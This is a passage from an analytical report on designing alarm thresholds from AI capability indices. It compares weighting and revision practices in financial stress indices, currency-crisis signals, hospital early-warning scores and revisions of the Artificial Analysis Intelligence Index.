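When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests a third. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training for reasoning, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, on both the public ECI and the AECI. Each company's trend therefore bent once, and Anthropic's bend may be the result of the same advance reaching it later. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the 2024 bend, because the assistants of that time were too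 weak.

This would also help explain why the ratio is lower with all developers included. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so for the industry as a whole it already contains much of OpenAI's faster growth, and a faster baseline gives a smaller ratio. AI could still have made a large contribution, however. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 but that AI accounts for most of it now. Growth should settle at its new rate if the cause was a one-off advance in reasoning, but it should keep accelerating if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, in which case a line with a single bend would eventually fit badly.

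### Breakpoint, data, benchmarks and weights

The published slope ratios differ for several reasons, and the table separates those with figures.

| What changed | Index | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakpoint | AECI, April 2026 | 1.86, 2.00 or 4.28 |
| Data window | Ho and colleagues | 1.95 from 2023 onwards, 1.7 with older data |
| Developers included | METR's analysis | 1.9 for Anthropic, 1.4 for all |
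| Various analysis choices | METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

There is less direct evidence on how the choice of benchmarks affects the slope ratio. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and found that overall growth was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. They did not report how the slope ratio changed, and a rise of only 3% would have taken it past 2. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers publicise with ones they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

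None of these figures isolates the effect of the weights. Dropping a benchmark sets its weight to zero, but it also removes information that links models to one another. METR's range may reflect some changes in weights along with other choices. Ho and colleagues mention that users could give more weight to the benchmarks they trust most, but did not test how this would affect the detector.

The weights would affect the slope ratio only if the signals' own slope ratios differed. In an index that is a weighted sum, the slope ratio is an average of the signals' ratios, in which each signal counts in proportion to its share of the index's early growth. Suppose scores on software tasks grew by 10 points a year and now grow by 30, a ratio of 3, while scores on knowledge tests grew by 20 and now grow by 24, a ratio of 1.2.

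| Weight on software | Early growth | Recent growth | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17.0 | 25.8 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 27.0 | 1.80 |
| 70% | 13.0 | 28.2 | 2.17 |

Only the last set of weights would pass a threshold of 2. If both signals had sped up by the same factor, the weights would make no difference. Weights are therefore most likely to determine whether the alarm goes off when progress speeds up in some skills and not in others. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which may not be typical of AI research as a whole.

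A benchmark's influence on the ECI and AECI also changes as models improve. Suppose one group of benchmarks implies that capability is growing by 10 points a year and another implies 20, both starting from zero. With equal weights, the index rises by 15 points in the first year. If the weight on the faster group then climbs to 75% during the second year, the index rises by 20 points, giving a slope ratio of 1.33 even though neither group has sped up.

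Anyone with the scores could easily run a test with random weights. They would keep the benchmarks, models, data window and breakpoint fixed, multiply each benchmark's errors in the fit by a random weight, and see how often the slope ratio passes 2. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, could do this for the AECI, because most of the benchmarks are internal.

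## Comparisons of weighting schemes in finance and hospital care

Financial crises and medical emergencies, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for researchers to compare warning systems by how many events they miss, how many false alarms they raise and sometimes how many hours of warning they give. In finance, simple weights have mostly matched or beaten weights from factor analysis. Hospitals record far more events, and a score fitted to hospital data can beat one set by experts.

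### Canadian financial stress

Large, mature economies have few outright financial crises, so Illing and Liu (2003), in *An Index of Financial Stress for Canada*, used a survey in place of a crisis record. They sent questionnaires to 40 senior policymakers and economists at the Bank of Canada, asking how stressful various past events had been for the Canadian financial system. The stock market crash of October 1987 ranked as the most stressful. Illing and Liu used the answers to classify 55 of the 276 months they studied as stressful.

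Illing and Liu's index combines nine daily series on banks, the currency, shares and debt, such as the gap between interest rates on corporate and government bonds. Equal-variance weighting averages the z-scores of the series. Credit weighting weights each market by its share of total credit in the economy. Illing and Liu also tried factor analysis and averaging each series' percentile rank in its own history. They then repeated the comparison, replacing the original measures for bank shares, the stock market and the currency with volatility estimates. An index signalled stress when it rose more than one standard deviation above its median.

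| Weights | Stressful months missed, original series | False alarm rate, original series | Stressful months missed, volatility series | False alarm rate, volatility series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | 13% | 33% | 25% | 38% |
| Equal variance | 15% | 41% | 27% | 40% |
| Percentile ranks | 22% | 42% | 33% | 41% |
| Factor analysis | 45% | 41% | 44% | 42% |

With the original series, factor analysis missed about 25 of the 55 stressful months, equal-variance weights missed eight, and credit weights missed seven. Illing and Liu recommend credit weights. The case for them is that they have a lower false alarm rate and are easy to explain. The one-month difference from equal-variance weights is too small to matter.

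Factor analysis probably did badly because the markets did not move together closely enough. No two series had a correlation above 0.5, even in stressful periods, so a single common factor leaves out much of the stress that appears in only one market. Switching to the volatility series raised the miss rate by 12 percentage points for both credit and equal-variance weights, far more than the difference in miss rate between the two schemes. Sha and Zhao's tests on AI benchmarks also suggested that the choice of signals can matter more than the choice of weights.

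The comparison probably overstates how well Illing and Liu's preferred index performs, because they used the survey both to choose the series and to judge the indices, and the index was the best of 15 combinations of weights and series. The survey may also have missed a stressful period. Every index rose sharply in 1984, when respondents saw little stress, but Illing and Liu think they should perhaps have asked about that year's fall in oil prices and rise in interest rates. Their index measures present stress, so the study gives no lead times.

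### Financial conditions in 18 countries

Arrigoni, Bobasu and Venditti (2020), in *The simpler the better*, used monthly data from 1995 to 2020 for 18 countries that produce about 70% of the world's output. They compared a factor model whose weights change over time with two indices whose weights they set by judgement. The first index gives half its weight to signs of stress, namely volatile share prices and wide gaps between interest rates. The second gives more weight to the level of interest rates and to share valuations.

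Each index was combined with standard economic data, such as growth and inflation, to predict banking crises one quarter ahead. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis quarter than to a randomly chosen quiet one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The second column comes from the revised paper, *The simpler, the better* (2021), which used a newer edition of the crisis database.

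| Index added to the economic data | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.606 | 0.678 |
| Factor model | 0.655 | 0.676 |
| Judgement, favouring signs of stress | 0.686 | 0.769 |
| Judgement, favouring interest rates | 0.629 | 0.692 |

The stress-weighted index ranked first in both papers. The factor model improved on the economic data in the 2020 paper but added nothing in the 2021 paper, although the countries and years were the same. The most likely reason is that the two papers dated the crises differently. If so, even in a field with recorded crises, revising the record can change how well a weighting scheme appears to perform. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the results, since the interest-rate index did worse than the factor model in the 2020 paper.

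Judgement also leaves room for hindsight, because anyone choosing weights in 2020 knew which series had jumped in the 2008 crisis. The journal version, *Measuring Financial Conditions using Equal Weights Combination* (2022), removes much of that discretion by weighting every series equally. The index's builders still choose whether a rise in each series counts as strain or relief. For example, they count a falling currency as a strain on emerging economies, which often borrow in dollars, but as a relief for advanced ones, whose exports become cheaper.

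The equally weighted index was a significant predictor of banking crises when tested by itself, while the factor model and the first principal component were not. For currency crises, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Arrigoni and colleagues also tested how well each index predicted the range of likely changes in industrial production, using only earlier data to fit the predictions. Across the 18 countries and the euro area, equal weights predicted best in 10, principal components in five and the factor model in four.

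That lead is weaker evidence for equal weights than it looks. If the three methods were equally good and the cases independent, equal weights would still come first in at least ten cases in about 6% of such tests. The cases are not independent, because the 2008 crisis hit most of these countries together and the euro area figures come from Germany, France and Italy.

In Germany and Japan, both statistical methods gave most of the weight to long-term interest rates, with a negative sign. As rates fell over the period, the indices rose, wrongly indicating that borrowing was becoming harder. In Italy, neither method's index showed the 2008 crisis. Only three of the 36 correlations among the nine series exceeded 0.3, so the series had little common movement, and the methods relied heavily on one or two of them. Long trends could distort an AI index in the same way.

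### Weighting signals by their past errors

Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, treated each economic indicator as a switch. It signals when it passes a threshold, and the signal is correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Kaminsky later added the signals into one index, weighting each by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, give the ratio as

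noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

A and C are the numbers of pre-crisis months with and without a signal, and B and D are the same counts for quiet months. The ratio is therefore the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. The next table uses invented data for 20 pre-crisis months and 80 quiet months.

| Indicator | Signals before crises | Signals in quiet months | Noise-to-signal ratio | Weight |
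| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 5 |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 2 |
| Z | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 | 1 |

If X and Y signal in the same month, the index is 7. To turn this into a probability, the builder checks how often a crisis followed when the index had that value in the past.

Probability theory partly supports these weights. A signal from X multiplies the odds of a crisis by 5, from 20:80 to 10:8. If the indicators are independent given whether a crisis is coming, signals from X and Y together multiply the odds by 5 × 2 = 10. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the correct weights for a sum are ln 5 = 1.61 for X, ln 2 = 0.69 for Y and ln 1 = 0 for Z. Kaminsky's formula would give Z a weight of 1 even though it carries no information, so the builder has to remove such indicators first.

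The formula also double-counts related signals. In Berg and Pattillo's data, growth in the money supply relative to foreign reserves has a ratio of 0.39, and the change in reserves has a ratio of 0.44. A fall in reserves can trigger both signals, which together add about 4.8 (1/0.39 + 1/0.44) to the index, more than the 4.0 added by the best single indicator, an exchange rate far from its trend.

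The weights also depend heavily on the sample. Reinhart and colleagues found that output and share prices were among the best indicators. When Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the ratios with different countries and years, they got 1.14 for industrial production and 1.59 for share prices, so both signalled more often in quiet months than before crises.

Berg and Pattillo then estimated the composite for 23 countries using data up to April 1995 and tested it on data from May 1995 to December 1997, which includes the start of the Asian financial crisis.

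| Result | Alarm at 25% probability | Alarm at 50% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 31 of 122 (25%) | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| Alarms that were false | 52 of 83 (63%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

At the lower threshold, a crisis followed within two years of 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of those without. The composite was therefore better than guessing, but it missed most crises and most of its alarms were false. Adding the current account and the level of money relative to reserves as signals raised the share of pre-crisis months with an alarm to 32%. A correct alarm did not show when in the two years the crisis would come.

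The composite had some success in ranking countries, and its forecasts explained 28% of the variation in how severely the 1997 crises hit them. The other two models Berg and Pattillo tested produced no useful forecasts. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* extended the signals method and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. These results are for whole warning systems, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

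Berg and Pattillo also warn that governments or lenders might respond to an alarm and prevent the crisis. The useful alarm would then count as false. A laboratory that paused a dangerous project after an alarm would create the same problem for an AI index.

### The European Central Bank's stress index

The European Central Bank's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress, or CISS, responds to how closely markets move together. Hollo, Kremer and Lo Duca introduced it in 2012. It measures stress in five parts of the financial system, including the bond, share and currency markets, and combines them as

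CISS = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ (wᵢsᵢ)(wⱼsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the stress in market i on a scale from 0 to 1, wᵢ is that market's fixed weight, and ρᵢⱼ is the recent correlation between markets i and j. With only two markets, this becomes

(w₁s₁)² + (w₂s₂)² + 2ρ(w₁s₁)(w₂s₂)

Suppose two markets each have a weight of 0.5 and a stress level of 0.8. The index is 0.32 if the correlation between them is 0, 0.48 if it is 0.5, and 0.64 if it is 1. A small rise in stress in either market adds twice as much to the index at a correlation of 1 as at 0, even though the weights are the same.

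Investors use the same formula to calculate portfolio risk, where losses on one asset matter less if the others are unlikely to fall at the same time. The reasoning suits systemic risk because a company that can't sell bonds may still be able to borrow from a bank or issue shares, but it loses those alternatives when all these markets are under stress together.

In Arrigoni and colleagues' tests for the euro area, the CISS ranked behind the equally weighted index, the principal component and the factor model at predicting industrial production a month ahead. However, the indices used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. Predicting output is also a different task from measuring how widely stress has spread. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2025) still describe agreement on how to measure financial distress as elusive in *CISS of death*, published more than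 a decade after the CISS appeared.

An AI index could use the same idea to warn when capability, incidents and safeguard failures all worsen together, but it would need a different measure of correlation. The CISS ranks each series against its own history and treats two markets as correlated when both are above, or both below, the middle of their ranges. AI signals that keep setting records would stay near the top of their ranges, so they would look almost perfectly correlated even if they were unrelated. Correlating each signal's departures from its own trend would avoid this.

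### The National Early Warning Score

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, to spot patients who are getting worse. Staff take seven measurements, including breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, and give each up to three points. A working group set the points largely by clinical judgement, starting from an earlier score developed on patient data.

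For example, a patient with a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point) scores 5 if everything else is normal. A score of 5 triggers an urgent review, and a score of 7 triggers an emergency response. Three points on any one measurement also trigger a review, even if all the other readings are normal.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared NEWS with three commercial scores fitted to patient data. It used about 363,000 stays at seven American hospitals to test how well each score predicted death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours.

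| Score | How the weights were set | Area under the ROC curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eCART | Fitted to data | 0.895 |
| NEWS | Mostly by experts | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Fitted to data | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Fitted to data | 0.808 |

Of the three scores fitted to data, eCART had a clear advantage and the other two had none. When thresholds were set to catch as many cases as a NEWS of 5, every score gave a median warning of at least 20 hours. The weights don't fully explain eCART's lead, because it also uses laboratory results and recent trends. Edelson also has a financial interest in eCART. More than 16,000 patients in this study deteriorated, whereas Illing and Liu's data contained 55 stressful months, so estimation error is a much smaller obstacle to fitted weights here than in the forecast combination puzzle.

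### What could carry over to AI

The evidence against factor analysis is most relevant to an index that mixes benchmarks with incidents and failed safeguards, because these signals may move as separately as financial markets do. It is much less relevant to an index of benchmarks alone, because benchmarks are far more closely correlated.

Noise-to-signal weights can't be calculated for catastrophes that have never happened. With no recorded event, A and C are both zero and the hit rate is undefined. A builder can still measure how often each signal passes its threshold in quiet months, and raise the thresholds of signals that pass constantly. But this measure can't be the basis for weights, because a signal that never goes off would score perfectly. Smaller events, such as serious cyber attacks, would make it possible to calculate a hit rate, though the resulting weights might not suit a larger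 or different disaster.

Illing and Liu's survey is easier to copy. A panel could rate how worrying past AI developments were, without seeing any index, and the builder could then check which weights best match the ratings. This would test agreement with the panel's judgement, not the ability to predict harm. To limit hindsight bias, the builder should choose the signals before collecting the ratings, which Illing and Liu did not do.

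Error rates from finance don't transfer to AI indices. Financial stress usually returns to normal after a crisis, so an alarm threshold of one standard deviation above the median keeps roughly the same meaning from one decade to the next. Most AI signals keep rising, so an alarm with that threshold would eventually go off and stay on.

An AI index could adopt the single-measurement rule from NEWS and trigger a review whenever any one signal reaches an extreme level, whatever its weight in the total. This rule does not require a record of past disasters.

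## Fixing weights in advance or re-estimating them

Berg and Pattillo got quite different weights for their currency-crisis signals when they used data from other countries and years. The builder of any long-running index faces the same problem and has to decide whether to change the weights as new data arrive.

An index builder can fix the weights permanently, revise them only on set dates, such as every January, or refit them whenever new data come in. The builder can also fix a rule that determines the weights. Such a rule might divide half the total weight equally among the benchmarks on which the best model still scores below 90%, so that a benchmark loses its share once it becomes too easy. The ECI works partly like this, since a benchmark loses influence as models approach its ceiling.

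With fixed weights, the index value for March stays the same unless someone corrects the data. If the builder refits the weights in December and recomputes the whole series, the March value changes, and an alarm that went off in March may move to January or vanish.

### The case for fixed weights

Fixed weights stop people from adjusting the index after they have seen the result. In the earlier example with software and knowledge tests, a weight of 70% on software set off the alarm and a weight of 50% did not. Both weights are defensible, so a company that wanted to avoid an alarm could argue for 50% in good faith. Freedom to choose the weights afterwards can also produce false alarms. Suppose a builder tries five sets of weights, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and announces an alarm if any of them gives one. If the five are independent, the chance of a false alarm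 rises to 23%.

This matters even if nobody cheats, because people check the data more closely after an alarm than after a quiet month. As a result, they will find more errors whose correction cancels an alarm than errors that hid one.

Fixed weights also leave past alarms as issued, which lets outsiders count how many were false.

### The case for re-estimating

Fixed weights make an index understate progress when benchmarks saturate. Suppose an index averages five benchmarks that each rise by 10 points a year, so the index also rises by 10. When two of them reach 100%, the index slows to 6 points a year, although the models are improving as fast as before. If progress on the other three then doubles, the index rises by 12 points a year. That is a slope ratio of 1.2 relative to the original 10 points a year, so an alarm set at 2 would not go off.

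Some signals disappear or become unreliable. In the 1970s, the US leading index lost a series on new businesses because the agency responsible stopped producing it. METR still publishes time horizons, but Globaia notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026.

A signal's meaning can change too. A new law requiring companies to report AI incidents would raise the incident count even if harm stayed the same. Fixed public weights also let developers see which benchmarks to train for, and once they do, those benchmarks no longer measure what they did before.

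### How re-estimated variances can hide an alarm

Re-estimating inverse-variance weights reduces the weight on a rising signal, because the rise counts as variance. If the signal surges, the index can fall.

An example index combines two tests, A and B, each measured as points above or below its usual level. For eight quarters the tests move independently between 1 and −1, so each has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The index has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the builder sets the alarm at three times that, or 2.1. From the ninth quarter, A rises sharply while B stays at 0. The table compares re-estimating the variances each quarter from all the data so far with keeping those from the first eight quarters.

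| Quarter | Test A | Refitted variance of A | Refitted weight on A | Index, refitted | Index, frozen baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 16.3 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 6.0 |

The alarm goes off in the tenth quarter with the frozen baseline but never with the refitted index, which falls by half while the danger triples.

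A larger surge would not help. After n quiet quarters, a single reading of x on test A gives a refitted index of

x / (2 + x²/(n + 1))

The reading grows in proportion to x, but its effect on the variance grows in proportion to x², so the index has a maximum of √((n + 1)/8), which it reaches when x = √(2(n + 1)). With eight quiet quarters, the maximum is 1.06, half the alarm threshold. The builder would need 35 quiet quarters, almost nine years, before a single reading, however large, could trigger the alarm.

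Equally weighted z-scores have a milder form of the same fault. If the builder includes the latest reading when calculating the mean and standard deviation of nine readings, that reading can never lie more than √8, or 2.8, standard deviations from the mean. An alarm set at three standard deviations of a single signal therefore could not go off in the ninth quarter. Refitted factor weights are vulnerable for a different reason, which is that a signal that breaks away from the others becomes less correlated with them.

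Writing the rule down in advance does not prevent this, because inverse-variance weighting is already a fixed rule and the problem comes from the data it uses. If the builder refits the weights without the latest four readings, the index reaches about 3.8 in the tenth quarter and the alarm goes off. Estimating measurement error from repeated runs of the same test also works, because the runs need not differ more from each other when the score rises.

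A frozen baseline makes any error in the estimated weights permanent. If the noise is normal and both tests are equally noisy, the right weight on each is 0.5, but a weight on A estimated from eight quarters would fall between 0.26 and 0.74 in 80% of cases. The baseline should also measure only the scatter around each signal's trend.

### The recession that an index missed

Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, designed three indices for the US economy. They built the index of current activity with a factor model. Their leading index combined seven series, only two of which were in the government's leading index, to forecast growth over the next six months. Their recession index gave the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. Stock and Watson found interest rates particularly useful, including the gap between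 private and public borrowing costs.

Stock and Watson estimated their model on data from January 1959 to September 1988 and published its readings every month from May 1989. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) reports that through September 1990 the model's errors in forecasting growth were half as large as in the data used to build it. But neither the leading index nor the recession index predicted the sharp economic contraction that began in October 1990.

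In their post-mortem, Stock and Watson tested several explanations, including the mathematical structure of the model and their definition of a recession, which required growth to stay below a threshold for six months in a row or for seven months out of nine. They ruled out both and blamed the choice of series. According to the 1992 working paper, the specific problem was that they had relied on financial series in a recession that did not follow particularly tight monetary policy. The recessions of the early 1980s, by contrast, resulted from the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson write that the immediate cause in 1990 was a sharp fall in consumer spending after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices jumped.

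Refitting the weights more often would probably not have helped Stock and Watson in 1990. When they later reviewed 45 indicators, they found that almost all had failed to give a warning that year. The few that did, such as building permits, consumer expectations and share prices, had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. A refit in the summer of 1990 would have used data from those earlier recessions, which gave little basis for weighting these indicators heavily. Stock and Watson say the hard part is identifying the right indicators beforehand.

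An AI index fitted to past incidents could fail in the same way if the next serious incident had a different cause. Equal weights would have helped only if the builder had happened to include the few series that worked.

### Judging an index by its revised history

The official US leading index combines about ten series, including share prices, building permits and new claims for unemployment insurance. Its builders scale the series to equal volatility, much as in an average of z-scores, and have changed the list several times since the 1930s. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) tested the index with the figures forecasters had at each date instead of later revisions. According to the summary in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003), the revised history of the index predicted industrial production, but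 the real-time version did not. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the list explained the difference. If statisticians choose series because they fit past recessions, the recomputed index will appear to have predicted those recessions.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, dispute this explanation. They attribute most of the changes to better data, series that deteriorated or ended, and new research. In their real-time tests, the index improved forecasts of a broad measure of current activity even when they let the list change as it had historically. They concede that they can't rule out that series were chosen for how well they fit past data.

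Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the leading index could forecast industrial production in real time after all. But for the broad measure that McGuckin and Ozyildirim used, simple forecasts from the measure's own past were not significantly less accurate than forecasts using the index. The later studies weaken the original finding but don't agree on where the index is useful.

The Conference Board's 1996 revision shows how changing an index's components can alter its record of warnings. The Board dropped a volatile series on materials prices and added the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. In the recomputed history, the average lead before six recessions fell from 12 months to 9, and two false signals disappeared. Giving up three months of lead to remove two false signals may have been worthwhile. But the Board already knew the outcomes of those years when it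 revised the index, so the improvement is weak evidence that the new components will give fewer false signals in future.

### Five revisions in ten months

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, revises its Intelligence Index far more often. In January 2026, version 4.0 removed the well-known tests MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The best models had largely mastered these tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the replacements as tests of work people are paid to do.

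In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which gave more weight to multi-step tasks. It also removed IFBench, a test of instruction following, because it no longer separated the leading models.

Scores can change even when the weights stay fixed. Version 4.1.1, in August, kept the same weights but changed the AI models that grade the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most scores moved by less than a point, though one model, Muse Spark 1.2, gained 2.7.

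Two more versions followed within days of each other in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It also doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder to game. Version 4.3 switched to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and replaced a test of banking customer service with one of business workflows.

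In version 5, released on October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share to 60% and gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. The table compares these weights with those of version 4.1.

| Test | Version 4.1, June (%) | Version 5, October (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 20 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15 |
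| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | – | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | – | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16 | 10 |
| FrontierCode (changes to real software) | – | 15 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | 15 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 6 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – |
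| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and guessing) | 12 | 15 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over documents) | 6 | – |

In just over four months, 62% of the weight moved to different tests, counting a new edition of a test as the same test. All four tests that appear in both columns had changed edition, so no test in version 4.1 carried over unchanged.

Each revision has a sensible reason, and the index is probably a better guide to which model to use than it would be if it still used the 2025 tests, but it is almost unusable as a record of progress. The best score was 69 in August 2025, according to the pseudonymous blogger datamager. It was 51 in January 2026, 61 at the end of May, 63 in August and 58 on the day version 5 came out. An alarm set at 59 would have been on, off, on and off again while AI kept improving.

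The revisions also changed the gaps between models' scores. The table shows four models' scores before and after the move to version 4.1. The earlier scores come from the May 31 listing in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) on lmlearning.cn, a site that copies the ranking.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
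| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led Kimi K2.6 by 7 points at the end of May and by 13 in the middle of June. In October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) went from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weights, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. The wider gap may well be more accurate, particularly if developers had tuned some models to public tests. But an alarm based on changes in the gap would have responded to the revision.

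A growth alarm would have had similar trouble. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings was 10 points in version 4.3 and 20 in version 5. If other gaps also doubled, progress would appear twice as fast to a builder who continued the old series with the new scores without adjusting them.

Some changes to an index would not show up in its table of weights. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which rank models by pairwise comparisons. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, and converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. It may update this range of 500 to 2,500 as models improve. Moving the range up by 500 would lower the index score of nearly any leading model by 3.75 points.

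Artificial Analysis still ranks the leading models with its Intelligence Index, but alongside version 5 of that index it launched a Progress Index for tracking models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an IRT estimate of general capability and uses it for its time-series charts. The change came too late for Globaia's dashboard of AI risks, which had used the Intelligence Index to show the race between laboratories since 2023. Version 5 covered only the newest models, so Globaia switched to the ECI in November.

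### Refitting the ECI and AECI

The ECI can add new benchmarks without such breaks because it estimates how hard each one is. But Epoch AI refits the index periodically, and it has replaced the least-squares fit of Ho and colleagues with a Bayesian one. Each refit can change every model's score, even for models that nobody has retested. Globaia warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points.

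Part of the shift comes from the two fixed points of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth and change nothing else. The scale keeps that lead at 20 points, so every other model's distance from 130 is divided by 1.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174, would drop to 130 + 44/1.1 = 170. At the 14 points a year that Epoch found for reasoning models, that drop equals more than three months of progress. A level alarm set at 172 would go off with the original score but not with the refitted one.

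Anthropic notes that each snapshot of the AECI refits everything, which shifts earlier values, so two AECI scores are comparable only if they come from the same snapshot. A slope ratio is safer to compare across snapshots because it does not depend on the scale's unit, but a refit can still change it by moving recent models relative to old ones.

A revision that barely changes how an index ranks models can still greatly change a growth rate calculated from it. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate capability and measure how fast the price of a given quality of AI was falling. The estimated decline was 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. In a preregistered check, Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but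 the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate.

### Linking old and new versions

A builder who has to change the index can convert old scores to the new scale, using models that have scores on both. Subtracting the average difference is not enough. In the table of four models, scores fell by 8 points on average, but the distances between them roughly doubled as well. A straight line fitted to the four pairs captures both changes:

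new score = 2 × old score − 66

This conversion gives 56, 54, 48 and 42. The actual scores were 56, 55, 46 and 43. The threshold has to be converted too, so an alarm at 60 on the old scale moves to 54 on the new one. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under version 4.1. Without linking, the record appears to fall from 61 in May to 60 in June. With linking, Fable 5's score would be 63 on the old scale, 2 points above the May record.

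With only four models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope of 2 runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, which is too wide to rely on. With 15 models of similar spread and scatter, it would narrow to between 1.65 and 2.35, but growth rates would still be uncertain by up to 18% after a single version change. Going from version 4.0 to version 5 takes at least five version changes. If their errors were independent, the combined error would typically be about 18% and could easily be twice that. An 18% error is enough to turn a slope ratio of 1.7 into 2.0.

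Linking also can't undo a change in what the index measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 2 points lower under version 4.1 than the line predicts, possibly because the new version gives more weight to long tasks. Converting its old score could not have revealed this shortfall.

Examination boards face the same problem, and they repeat a few questions from earlier papers to tell a harder paper from a weaker group of students. Datamager argues that this doesn't suit AI, because repeated questions leak into training data, and instead uses the models as fixed points. A released model doesn't change, so the method freezes its published score and estimates each new benchmark's difficulty from how the old models perform on it. In datamager's reconstruction of four eras of the Artificial Analysis index, adding new benchmarks did not change old scores, as the method guarantees. The same change of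 version had moved the official scores by about 30% on average.

Calibrating new benchmarks against anchor models with fixed estimates lets the list of benchmarks change without altering past alarms. However, an early mistake stays in the scale. If the first estimate of an anchor model is two points too high, every benchmark calibrated against it will carry part of that error, whereas a full refit could correct it. A builder could publish both series, one frozen for the alarm and one refitted for the best current estimate.

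### Agreeing on revisions beforehand

Running the old and new versions side by side provides the models needed for linking and shows whether both give an alarm. This takes time. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) describes a gallery of 110 AI models, only 15 of which had version 5 scores six days after that version was released. The builder should also decide in advance what to do if the versions disagree. Acting when either gives an alarm means more false alarms, and waiting for both means more misses. Relying on the old version until a set date avoids changing the error rates during the overlap.

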